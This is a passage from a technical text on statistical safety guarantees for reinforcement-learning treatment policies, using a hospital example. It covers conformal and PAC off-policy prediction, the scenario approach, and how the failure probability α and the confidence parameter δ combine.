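ORLC's guarantee that certificates shrink assumes that its policy runs in every episode, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone takes over during online learning. In the running example, Fast's gap bound falls below 0.2 only after about 150 patients. A hospital that required a bound below 0.2 from the first patient would always take over, and the agent would learn only from treatments the doctors chose. Dann and colleagues also suggest responses that let the episode go ahead, such as charging a customer less when the certificate is poor.

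The value certificate also gives a crude limit on the probability of catastrophe. In the running example, a value of at least 0.943 means a failure probability of at most 5.7%. To establish a limit of 0.5% this way, the hospital would need to certify a value of at least 0.995. No correct certificate could do this for Fast or Steady, even though Steady causes no catastrophes.

One bad outcome is weak evidence about whether a certificate was correct, but the hospital can check many certificates together. If all of them are correct and returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return of 1,000 patients will fall more than 0.039 below the average lower end of their certificates less than 5% of the time. A hospital that gave all 1,000 patients Fast would normally pass this check, even though about ten of them would have a catastrophe.

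## Guarantees about the outcome of an episode

Two patients on Fast can have the same correct certificate and still end with returns of 1 and 0, because a certificate describes an average. Other methods use the log D and a new patient's background X to compute a range C_D(X) for that patient's own return G, and they limit the probability that G falls outside it. The value of this limit depends on what else the probability averages over.

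### Three strengths

A miss is a return that falls outside its range. For a fixed dataset D, m(D) is the probability of a miss over all future patients, and m(D, x) is the probability of a miss among patients with background x.

| Guarantee | Requirement | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | E_D[m(D)] ≤ α | datasets and patients |
| Two-level | Pr_D[m(D) ≤ α] ≥ 1−δ | patients |
| Conditional on the starting situation | Pr_D[for all x: m(D, x) ≤ α] ≥ 1−δ | only the chance in one patient's treatment |

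The difference between the marginal and two-level guarantees matters when failures are shared. If a miss means a failed treatment, the earlier examples of independent and shared failures both meet the marginal requirement with α = 0.01. A two-level guarantee with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.005 rules out the shared case, in which one log in 100 leads to a policy that always fails. But a two-level guarantee can also be weaker than the marginal one. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it allows five logs in 100 to lead to a policy that always fails, so the average failure rate could be almost 6%.

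Wan, Li and Wu (2025) call the two-level form PAC in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*. The name fits better here than in most of reinforcement learning because the inner statement bounds a probability, as it does in Valiant's classification problems.

### How coverage varies between datasets

Conformal prediction is a standard way to obtain a marginal guarantee. The hospital trains any model that predicts returns and sets aside n calibration patients whose data are not used in training. Each calibration patient gets a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual return. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the range for a new patient contains every return whose score would be at most the 91st smallest calibration score.

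If the new patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 91 is 91/101, or about 90.1%. This holds even for a bad model, but the ranges will then be wide.

The 101 places are equally likely only before the calibration patients are known. Once they are known, the 91st score is a fixed number, and the share of future patients below it, called the coverage, may be more or less than 90%. If scores never tie, this share follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk.

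For 100 calibration patients and the 91st score, coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90.1%, but about 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 5.5% give coverage below 85%. The marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration sample occurs (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for n = 100 and 0.9 for n = 1,000. With 1,000 calibration patients, about one dataset in a million gives coverage below 85%, but nearly half of all datasets still give slightly less than 90%.

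A hospital that checks its ranges on new patients will see more variation in coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that testing on a finite group of patients adds binomial noise to the Beta distribution. With 100 calibration patients and 100 test patients, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points.

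### Why the limit cannot hold for every background

Marginal and two-level guarantees both average over patients. Suppose 90% of patients have a common condition and 10% have a rare one. If a method's ranges always contain the return for patients with the common condition and never for patients with the rare one, the method misses 10% of patients, which both guarantees allow at α = 0.1.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton et al., 2022) cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each background without further assumptions. For example, when backgrounds include continuous measurements such as blood pressure, a group of very similar patients might make up one millionth of the population. A log of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including none of them, so the method will nearly always compute the same range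 for this group regardless of how its members respond to treatment.

When α = 0.1, a range that is valid however they respond must include each possible return in at least 89.9% of datasets. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the range must therefore cover about nine tenths of that interval on average, and the hospital could have given such a range without any data.

Assumptions can make the problem solvable. If there are only a few groups of patients, the hospital can calibrate each one separately, as Taufiq and colleagues suggest, but each group then needs enough calibration patients. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that coverage for individual backgrounds approaches the target as the data grow, if the method learns the true quantiles of the outcome under the new policy. They call this assumption rather strong.

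### Old records and a new policy

Ordinary conformal prediction requires calibration patients and future patients to come from the same process. A hospital that changes its policy breaks this condition, because the patients in its records were treated according to the doctors' choices.

Taufiq and colleagues correct for the change with weights. Each calibration patient's weight is the probability of their outcome, given their background, under the new policy divided by the same probability under the old one. The method then uses a weighted quantile of the scores. In a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration records, its coverage stayed at 90% or 91% as the new policy moved further from the old one, while coverage without weights fell from 90% to 85%.

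They also tested ranges that were based on an estimate of the whole outcome distribution and were the same for every background. These ranges had roughly the required coverage or more, but were 2.7 to 4.3 times as wide.

The weights depend on a model of how outcomes respond to treatment, and errors in the weights can reduce coverage by up to half the average absolute error. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, avoid this model by drawing an imaginary treatment for each record and keeping the record only if the imaginary treatment matches the actual one.

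Suppose nine in ten patients in the log received Steady, and the new policy chooses each treatment half the time. Zhang and colleagues draw the imaginary treatment with probabilities proportional to the new policy's probability divided by the old one's, which gives 0.1 for Steady and 0.9 for Fast. The selection then keeps 9% of the log as Steady patients and 9% as Fast patients, matching the new policy's even split. Drawing the imaginary treatment from the new policy itself would keep the log's nine-to-one proportion. If the policies depend on the patient's background, the selection can also change the mix of patients, and a weight based on background alone corrects for this.

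If the hospital knows the behaviour policy exactly, the marginal guarantee holds for any sample size. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment on a short-video platform, where the behaviour policy was known. As in a safety test, they learned the new policy on one part of the data and evaluated it on the other. Four versions of the method had coverages between 89.6% and 91.0%, and the target was 90%.

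An episode with several decisions is kept only if the imaginary action matches the recorded one at every decision. If 18% of records match at each decision, as in the example, only about 19 in 100,000 five-decision episodes are kept.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, address this problem for episodes that never end. They take the rewards from k observed steps and add a random draw from a learned model of everything that follows. The correction for the change of policy then has to cover only k steps. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large calibration sets, and it falls short of 1−α by

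$$\tfrac12\,(\text{average weight error})+\sqrt{2L\gamma^kW}.$$

Here L is the highest density of the return distribution, γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay, and W is the average error of the learned return distribution. With γ = 0.8, k = 5 and LW = 0.01, the square root is 0.08, so a nominal 90% guarantee drops to 82% even with perfect weights. A larger k reduces this term but makes the weights harder to estimate. In simulations, coverage was close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, while ranges taken directly from the learned model covered too few returns.

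### PAC off-policy prediction

All these guarantees average over datasets. Taufiq and colleagues left open how to guarantee coverage for a fixed dataset when the policy changes, and Wan and colleagues provide a method for patients who each need one decision. If the hospital knows the behaviour policy, the method works as follows:

1. *Imitate the new policy.* For each record, divide the new policy's probability of the recorded treatment by the old policy's. Let B be the largest possible ratio. Keep the record with a probability equal to its ratio divided by B.
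2. *Split the data.* Put some of the kept records into a training part and the other M into a calibration part.
3. *Fit quantiles.* Use the training part to estimate a lower and an upper quantile of the return for each background, such as 5% and 95% for α = 0.1.
4. *Score the calibration patients.* A patient's score is the amount by which both ends of the range must move outward to just include the actual return. It is negative if the range could shrink and still include it.
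5. *Choose a cut-off.* Find the largest k for which a binomial variable with M trials and success probability α is at most k with probability no greater than δ. Then widen every range by the (M−k)-th smallest score.

For the log with nine Steady patients for every Fast patient, B is 5. The first step, called rejection sampling, keeps every Fast record and one in nine Steady records, which is 20% of the log. B is the same for all patients, so the mix of backgrounds does not change. The kept records are distributed exactly like records of independent patients treated under the new policy.

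Wan and colleagues' first theorem states that the resulting ranges satisfy

$$\Pr_D\big[m(D)\le\alpha\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The outer probability also includes the random choices in rejection sampling. To see why the theorem holds, suppose an amount of widening leaves a miss probability above α. The number of calibration patients outside those ranges is then binomial with a success probability above α, so it is at most k with probability no greater than δ. The algorithm can choose too little widening only if that number is at most k. Widening a range never excludes a return it already contained, so the proof has to cover only the borderline amount, and the algorithm does not have to divide δ among all possible amounts.

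The next table compares this cut-off with the conformal one for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Calibration patients | Method | Score used as cut-off | Average coverage | Datasets with coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Conformal | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 45% |
| 100 | PAC | 96th smallest | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | Conformal | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | PAC | 916th smallest | 91.5% | 4.9% |

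The PAC method's average coverage has to exceed the target so that few datasets fall below it, but the excess shrinks as the calibration set grows. With fewer than 29 calibration patients, the method returns an unlimited range, because even a sample without a miss would be too little evidence that coverage meets the target. A simpler approach is to use conformal prediction with a target raised by √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)), but this requires at least 150 calibration patients, because otherwise the raised target exceeds 100%.

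If the hospital has to estimate the behaviour policy, the limit on the miss probability rises from α to α + Δ_w, where Δ_w is the average absolute error in the policy ratios. The hospital cannot observe this error. Wan and colleagues bound it when the true policy belongs to a known finite list, but the policy doctors follow may not be on any such list.

Their simulations used 2,000 records, a continuous range of actions and a target coverage of 80%, with 1,000 repetitions. Taufiq and colleagues' method generally fell short of the target because its outcome model had the wrong form. Rejection sampling with the ordinary conformal cut-off reached the target in most cases, but did not control how often it would fall short. The PAC cut-off did, and the ranges grew only moderately as δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Rejection sampling keeps about half the records in this design, which leaves around 500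 for calibration. At δ = 0.01, the cut-off is the 421st smallest score, compared with the 401st for conformal prediction.

### A correct forecast of a catastrophe

Predicting a range for an outcome does not improve the outcome. Suppose the hospital uses the binomial cut-off to compute only a lower limit on the return under Fast, with 1,000 calibration patients, ten catastrophes among them, and δ = 0.05. At α = 0.05, up to 38 calibration patients may have returns below the limit, so the hospital can state a lower limit of 1, the best possible return. This limit is correct because up to 5% of patients may have returns below it, and only the 1% who suffer the catastrophe do. At α = 0.005, only one calibration patient may have a return below the limit, so the limit drops to 0.

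The hospital therefore needs to define failure and then choose α to match the failure rate it can accept. If failure means a return below 0.5, a lower limit of at least 0.5 shows that the failure probability is at most α, with confidence 1−δ over the data draw. At α = 0.005 the limit for Fast is 0, so the data do not support the claim that its failure probability is at most 0.005.

### Bounds on the whole distribution

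The hospital can avoid choosing α in advance by bounding the probability of every possible outcome at once. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* does this with an estimate of the new policy's return distribution. For n logged episodes with returns G_i, the estimated probability of a return of at most ν is

$$\widehat F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le\nu\},$$

where ρ_i is the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The method computes confidence intervals at several values of ν and divides δ among them. Since the probability of a return below ν can only rise with ν, these intervals also limit the distribution between the chosen values. The result is a lower curve F₋ and an upper curve F₊ with

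$$\Pr_D\big[\text{for all }\nu:\ F_-(\nu)\le\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)\le\nu]\le F_+(\nu)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

δ covers the data draw, and the inner probability describes the episode draw. For each threshold ν, the hospital can use F₊(ν) as its α. It may even change its definition of failure after seeing the data, because the same δ covers every threshold.

This flexibility can weaken the bound at any one threshold. If ten of 1,000 patients on Fast have a catastrophe, a standard band of equal width at every threshold gives an upper limit of 5.3% on the probability of a zero return at δ = 0.05. A binomial bound for that probability alone gives 1.7%. Users of the method can choose where to place the confidence intervals, so a hospital that cares mainly about catastrophes should place one at zero and give it most of δ.

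In the paper's experiments, which include a diabetes simulator, bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than bounds on the median. An approximate version based on resampling gave much tighter bounds but did not guarantee coverage. The method can allow for a limited change in the patient population. If the change shifts the probability of a return below any given threshold by at most 0.01, adding 0.01 to F₊ keeps the bound valid. Like other uses of importance sampling, the method works poorly for long episodes. It also gives one distribution for all patients, so the bound may be favourable even when a small group faces a high risk.

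Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the return distribution. Their algorithm, CODAC, estimates quantiles of the remaining return for each state and action. At each update it lowers all the quantiles by a penalty that is larger for actions that are rare in the log. Ma and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states, the estimates converge to values below the true quantiles at every level.

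The quantiles already describe the randomness within an episode, so whether this lower bound holds depends on which data were drawn. If the estimated 1% quantile is 0.6 and the bound is correct, at most 1% of episodes return less than 0.6. The bound applies to each starting state separately. A per-state bound does not contradict the impossibility result, because the theory assumes finitely many states and a log that contains every action in each logged state.

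The theory also assumes a smooth return distribution whose density never falls below some positive number. Fast violates this assumption because its return is always 0 or 1. Treatments with rare, sudden catastrophes probably violate it too, and a hospital would most want a bound on the tail for those treatments.

In two simulated robot navigation tasks, CODAC learned cautious policies from data collected by agents that were not risk-averse, which none of the competing methods did. But CODAC's penalty on every quantile does not help with every objective. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested it in a scheduling problem where only average completion time mattered. Even at its best setting, the penalty increased the average gap by 1.59% compared with penalising the mean alone. According to the paper, the penalty may still help with goals that are sensitive to the tail.

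### Limiting how far a policy may change

The methods so far evaluate a policy or, in CODAC's case, learn a new one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts an existing policy until its expected loss is at most α. If the loss is the failure indicator from the safety tests, α limits the probability of failure.

The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is already known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π_t that may be unsafe. It combines them as

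$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\{\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

The parameter β caps the ratio between the two policies' probabilities before rescaling. Suppose the safe policy gives Fast to 10% of patients and the optimised one gives it to 99%. At β = 0.1, both terms in the formula equal 0.01, so the combined policy gives each treatment to half the patients and has a catastrophe rate of 0.5%. A smaller β moves the combined policy towards the safe one, and a larger β moves it towards the optimised one.

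To choose β, the algorithm estimates risk by reweighting the losses in the safe policy's records and assuming that the next episode will have the largest possible loss. It starts with the most cautious value and raises β as long as the estimate does not exceed α. Without this procedure, choosing the least cautious candidate that looks safe would favour candidates whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

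The adjustment can be large when α is small. In the example with α = 0.005 and 1,000 records, the allowance for the next patient is nearly as large as α when β = 0.1. A single catastrophe in the log would make the algorithm choose a more cautious policy.

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and α is below one half, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]\ \le\ \alpha+(1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where s measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 0.005, an average change of 1% would raise the limit to about 0.015, three times the intended level. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical algorithm approximates them.

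This guarantee has no δ. Its expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the new episode, so the guarantee is marginal. Prinster and colleagues consider this natural for decisions about deploying a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action for a particular person. The guarantee also averages over datasets, so it does not protect a hospital's patients if the hospital has only one log and that log is misleading.

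Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments:

- *Medical answers.* A related method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the average share of false claims among those that remained at or below each chosen limit, and it retained at least as many true claims as the competing methods.
- *Choosing training data.* An algorithm selected examples for a prediction model on three datasets, subject to a limit of 20% on selections that violated a constraint. The method met the limit, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than one trained without the constraint.
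- *Designing sequences.* A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biomolecular design. Without control, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80%. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the final result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The last two experiments show that limiting risk need not reduce performance, but their limits are far looser than those a hospital would accept for catastrophes.

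Prinster and colleagues also compare their guarantee with the high-probability bounds of Seldonian safety tests and conclude that neither type is always better. A high-probability bound is more conservative and protects against the worst cases, while a bound on the expected loss is tighter on average but permits occasional violations. In their view, the main difference is that a Seldonian algorithm either certifies its own solution or returns none, whereas conformal policy control can take an unsafe policy from any source and restrict it until its expected risk is acceptable.

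### Harm compared with no treatment

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, define harm by comparison with what would have happened to the same person without treatment. If a treatment benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, a policy that maximises the average treats everyone. Jin and Egami consider outcomes that are either good (1) or bad (0) and require

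$$\Pr_{D,\,\text{person}}\big[\text{the policy treats the person and the treatment harms them}\big]\ \le\ \alpha.$$

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. But treatment harms a person only if they do badly with it and would have done well without it, so each observed outcome provides partial evidence. For example, a treated person who did well was not harmed. Jin and Egami use this kind of observable substitute for harm to test the hypothesis that treatment would harm each new person. The policy treats the person only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. In randomised experiments, the guarantee holds for any sample size and doesn't require a correct model of the outcomes. With ordinary hospital records, it holds only approximately in large samples, and only if the hospital can estimate well either how doctors chose treatments or how outcomes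 depend on treatment.

This guarantee is marginal too. Among m new people, the expected number harmed is at most mα, but most of that harm could come from a few unlucky datasets. The limit also applies to the share harmed among all people, including those the policy leaves untreated. With α = 0.01, a policy that treats only 2% of people could harm half of those it treats.

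## Combining the two probabilities, and what each costs in data

A two-level guarantee gives a hospital two numbers. α bounds the chance that a patient's episode fails, and δ bounds the chance that the hospital's log is misleading enough to make the first bound wrong. An insurer who sets a premium before the hospital has collected any data wants a single probability of failure.

### One probability from two

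Suppose p(D) is at most α except on a share b of the possible datasets, where b is at most δ. On those datasets the guarantee allows the policy to fail every patient. The probability of failure over both draws is the average of p(D), so

$$\Pr_{D,\tau}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb E_D[p(D)]\ \le\ (1-b)\,\alpha+b\ \le\ \alpha+\delta-\alpha\delta.$$

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0595. The formula is symmetric in α and δ, and its result is never below the larger of the two. A hospital that wants to claim an overall failure probability of one in a million this way needs both α and δ below one in a million. If α is one in a million but δ is still 0.05, the limit is about 5%.

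Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derived the same formula for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Their α is an upper bound on the chance that a system fails when it is needed. In place of δ, they use an expert's doubt that this bound holds. That doubt is a degree of belief, whereas δ is a frequency over datasets.

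The main example is the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted a limit of one in 1,000. Part of the informal reasoning was that someone fairly confident in the stronger limit could safely treat the weaker one as certain. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger limit.

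The formula is so demanding because it treats failure as certain whenever the limit α is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) instead uses a fallback limit q on the failure probability in that case, which gives an overall limit of (1−δ)α + δq. If engineers are 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is at most one in 1,000, the overall limit is about one in 100,000. Improving the main claim to one in a trillion would barely change this. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) suggests that safety analyses often already contain material for such fallback claims.

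A hospital may also know from long experience elsewhere that no treatment on its list fails in more than 1% of patients. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this fallback lowers the limit on the overall chance of failure from 5.1% to 0.145%.

Successful use also lowers the worst-case failure probability, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues start with an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. The worst-case failure probability is then 0.0105 before the system has run, 0.0030 after one success and 0.00057 after 50 successes. It never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how likely smaller values are.

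They also warn against using the combined probability to calculate the chance of a run without failures. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the combined probability is 5.95%, and applying it independently to each of 100 patients gives a 99.8% chance of at least one failure. The two-level guarantee limits that chance to about 65%, because failures due to a bad log occur together.

### From an overall rate back to two levels

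The marginal guarantees in the last section limit the average of p(D) to some number γ. A hospital can turn this into a two-level guarantee with Markov's inequality. Datasets on which p(D) is at least t contribute at least t times their probability to the average, so

$$\Pr_D[p(D)\ge t]\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{t}.$$

With γ = 0.01, up to 5% of datasets could lead to a policy that fails 20% of patients, or up to 1% could lead to a policy that fails every patient. To get α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the hospital would need γ = αδ = 0.0005.

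A two-level guarantee with α = δ = 0.001 therefore gives an overall rate of about 0.002, but recovering that guarantee through Markov's inequality requires an overall rate of 0.000001, because the inequality uses only the average of p(D). Where the distribution of p(D) is known, as for the coverage of conformal prediction, the hospital can derive a much stronger guarantee from the same overall rate.

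### Episodes without a failure

The combined formula treats α and δ alike, but reducing α takes far more data. The simplest case is a fixed policy that the hospital tests on n new, independent episodes and releases only if none of them fails. If the failure probability is above α, the policy passes with probability below (1−α)ⁿ. For this to be at most δ,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

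| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| α = 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| α = 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |

Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the number of episodes by less than five. Reducing α from 0.01 to one in a million multiplies it by about 10,000. A policy that fails 1% of patients gets through 299 episodes without a failure about 5% of the time, and through another 299 about 5% of those times, so each further block of the same size divides the remaining doubt by 20. But if failures are ten times rarer, they need ten times as many episodes to show up equally often. (The Hoeffding error bars for average returns also depend on δ only through a logarithm.)

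A hospital aiming for one in a million overall should therefore give most of that allowance to α. The split that needs the least data gives about 6% to δ and requires 17.7 million episodes without a failure. An equal split requires 29 million.

The hospital could also bound the overall probability directly, which takes far fewer episodes. A policy with failure probability p passes the n-episode test and then fails the next patient with probability p(1−p)ⁿ. This is largest at p = 1/(n+1), where it is roughly 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718, so about 368,000 episodes bring it down to one in a million. The combined formula needs many more episodes because it allows for a policy that always fails and still passes the test, which cannot happen. However, the direct bound is marginal, so, as with the safety tests, the failure rate among released policies can be much higher if few pass.

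### The scenario approach

This kind of test requires the policy to be chosen without looking at the test episodes. The scenario approach, a method from engineering, uses the same data to choose a decision and to put an upper bound on its probability of failure, and the amount of data it needs follows the same pattern.

Suppose each patient has a highest tolerable dose, and the log records it for N patients. The hospital wants to give everyone the same dose, as high as possible, and picks the lowest tolerance in the log. This dose harms a new patient only if their tolerance is lower. It can harm more than a share α of patients only if all N recorded patients came from the rest of the population, who tolerate it. The probability of that is below (1−α)ᴺ, so 299 patients are again enough for α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

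Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extend this to decisions that consist of d numbers. Each of N independent scenarios rules out some decisions, and the method picks the cheapest decision that none of them rules out. The set of decisions that a scenario allows must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed. If V is the probability that a new scenario would rule out the chosen decision, then

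$$\Pr[V>\alpha]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

For d = 1, the right-hand side is (1−α)ᴺ. The bound holds because at most d scenarios determine the decision, and removing any other scenario would leave it unchanged. The remaining scenarios then act much like a test set. The bound is exact for a large class of problems, so no tighter bound can hold for all convex problems.

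With d = 10 and δ = 0.00001, Campi and Garatti calculate that 2,942 scenarios are needed for α = 0.01 and 29,513 for α = 0.001. A simpler, slightly looser condition appears in a tutorial by Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+d\Big).$$

In one of their examples, a controller with d = 3 and α = 0.01 requires 5,206 scenarios for δ = 10⁻¹⁰. It would need 1,200 for δ = 0.05 and 9,811 for δ = 10⁻²⁰. They describe values this small as "in practice zero". According to *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016), values as low as 10⁻¹² are common in this field, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) still says that tightening δ takes little extra data.

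The amount of data a small α requires is a practical problem. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* that critical structures need failure probabilities below one in 10,000. Even at α = 0.001, ten times that limit, and δ = 0.05, the simpler condition requires 7,992 scenarios for a decision consisting of a single number, although the exact formula requires only 2,995. Their method makes the number of scenarios grow with a smaller power of 1/α, rather than with 1/α itself, by making assumptions about the tail of the distribution that let moderately bad scenarios provide information about extreme ones. Those assumptions are reasonable for wind loads or market losses, but the method would not help with Fast, because its patients either recover fully or suffer the catastrophe, with no milder cases to extrapolate from.

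The scenario approach also needs each scenario to show which decisions would have failed. A record of a patient's tolerance shows this for every dose, but most hospital records include only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose.

### Records from another policy

The 299 episodes must come from the policy under test. A hospital that cannot try the new policy has to extract them from a log of the old one. Wan and colleagues used rejection sampling for single decisions, and applying it to whole episodes shows how much logged data this requires.

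Suppose an episode has ten decisions and the new policy is at most twice as likely as the old one to take any action. The ratio of an episode's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one is then at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Rejection sampling keeps each logged episode with probability equal to its ratio divided by this maximum. The ratio averages 1 over the log, so the hospital keeps about one episode in 1,024. It therefore needs about 306,000 logged episodes to get 299 usable ones on average, and about 336,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least 299.

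If the old policy chose between two drugs by tossing a coin at each of ten steps, and the new policy always prescribes a particular one, only one logged episode in 1,024 follows the new policy from start to finish. With 20 steps instead of ten, about 314 million logged episodes would be needed. If the old policy had made the new policy's choice 90% of the time over ten steps, about 860 would be enough.

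The penalty multiplies the number of episodes that α and δ already require. When α and δ are both one in a million, that number is 13.8 million, and ten coin tosses raise it to about 14 billion.

Reweighting the episodes instead of discarding them does not remove the problem. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of steps if the ratios at different steps are independent and identically distributed. For ten coin tosses, it is again 1,024. One alternative the paper describes compares how often the two policies visit each state and action in the long run. This avoids multiplying ratios over an episode, but it can estimate only long-run averages. And if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes, a log of any size contains no evidence about that action's result.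 Without further assumptions, the hospital can then calculate only a range of possible values.

### When a tiny δ means little

A δ of 10⁻¹⁰ requires so little extra data because δ covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The calculation assumes that the records are independent, that future patients resemble past ones and, for many learning methods, that the true value function belongs to the assumed model class. Reducing δ does not make any of these assumptions more likely to hold.

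Suppose the 1,375 test patients come from 138 wards with about ten patients each, and that faulty drug batches make the treatment fail for an entire ward at a time. The test then contains only 138 independent results. A treatment that fails 1% of patients would pass with no failures about 25% of the time, though the stated δ is one in a million. Or suppose that 2% of future patients take a new drug that always makes the treatment fail, and nobody in the test took it. The failure rate will be at least 2%, however many patients were tested.

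Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the general problem. A calculated probability of a catastrophe X holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If η is the probability that the argument is flawed,

$$\Pr[X]=(1-\eta)\,\Pr[X\mid\text{sound}]+\eta\,\Pr[X\mid\text{flawed}].$$

In their example, the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument behind that figure has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million. For the hospital, X is the event that p(D) exceeds α, and η is the probability that an assumption is badly wrong. If the hospital cannot rule out that X is certain when an assumption is badly wrong, its total doubt is η + δ − ηδ.

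With η = 0.001 and α = 0.01, increasing the number of test patients from 688 to 1,375 reduces δ from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ and the total doubt from about 0.002 to 0.001. Doubling the number of patients again would reduce δ to about 10⁻¹² but leave the total practically unchanged.

The right value of η is hard to know. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also estimate from studies of drug charts that hospitals give the wrong dose 1–2% of the time. Both figures make 10⁻¹⁰ look implausible, although neither is about guarantees for learned policies.

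Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One analysis behind the safety report for a particle collider put the yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Physicists found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years, although the corrected estimate was even lower. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies similar arithmetic to structured arguments that an AI system is safe. If doubts about the supporting claims add up and one claim is held at 95% confidence, the conclusion can reach 95% only if all the others are certain.

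An unsound argument may also have overstated the risk, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated probability is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. A better defence of a small δ is that a hospital running many tests has to divide its total δ among them.

The hospital can also reduce η by testing its assumptions or using weaker ones. It can compare failure rates across wards and across years. If it suspects that patients on the same ward fail together, it can count wards instead of patients, and would then need 1,375 wards. A test on new episodes does not depend on a model class. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and adding a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. Two analyses of the same log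 are not independent, but a log analysis and a small, closely monitored trial come closer.

We can also learn from experience how often such guarantees turn out to be wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that companies and regulators collect this information. The zero-failure formula applies here as well. To conclude with 95% confidence that the assumptions fail in at most one application in 1,000, someone would have to check 2,995 comparable applications and find that the assumptions held in all of them.
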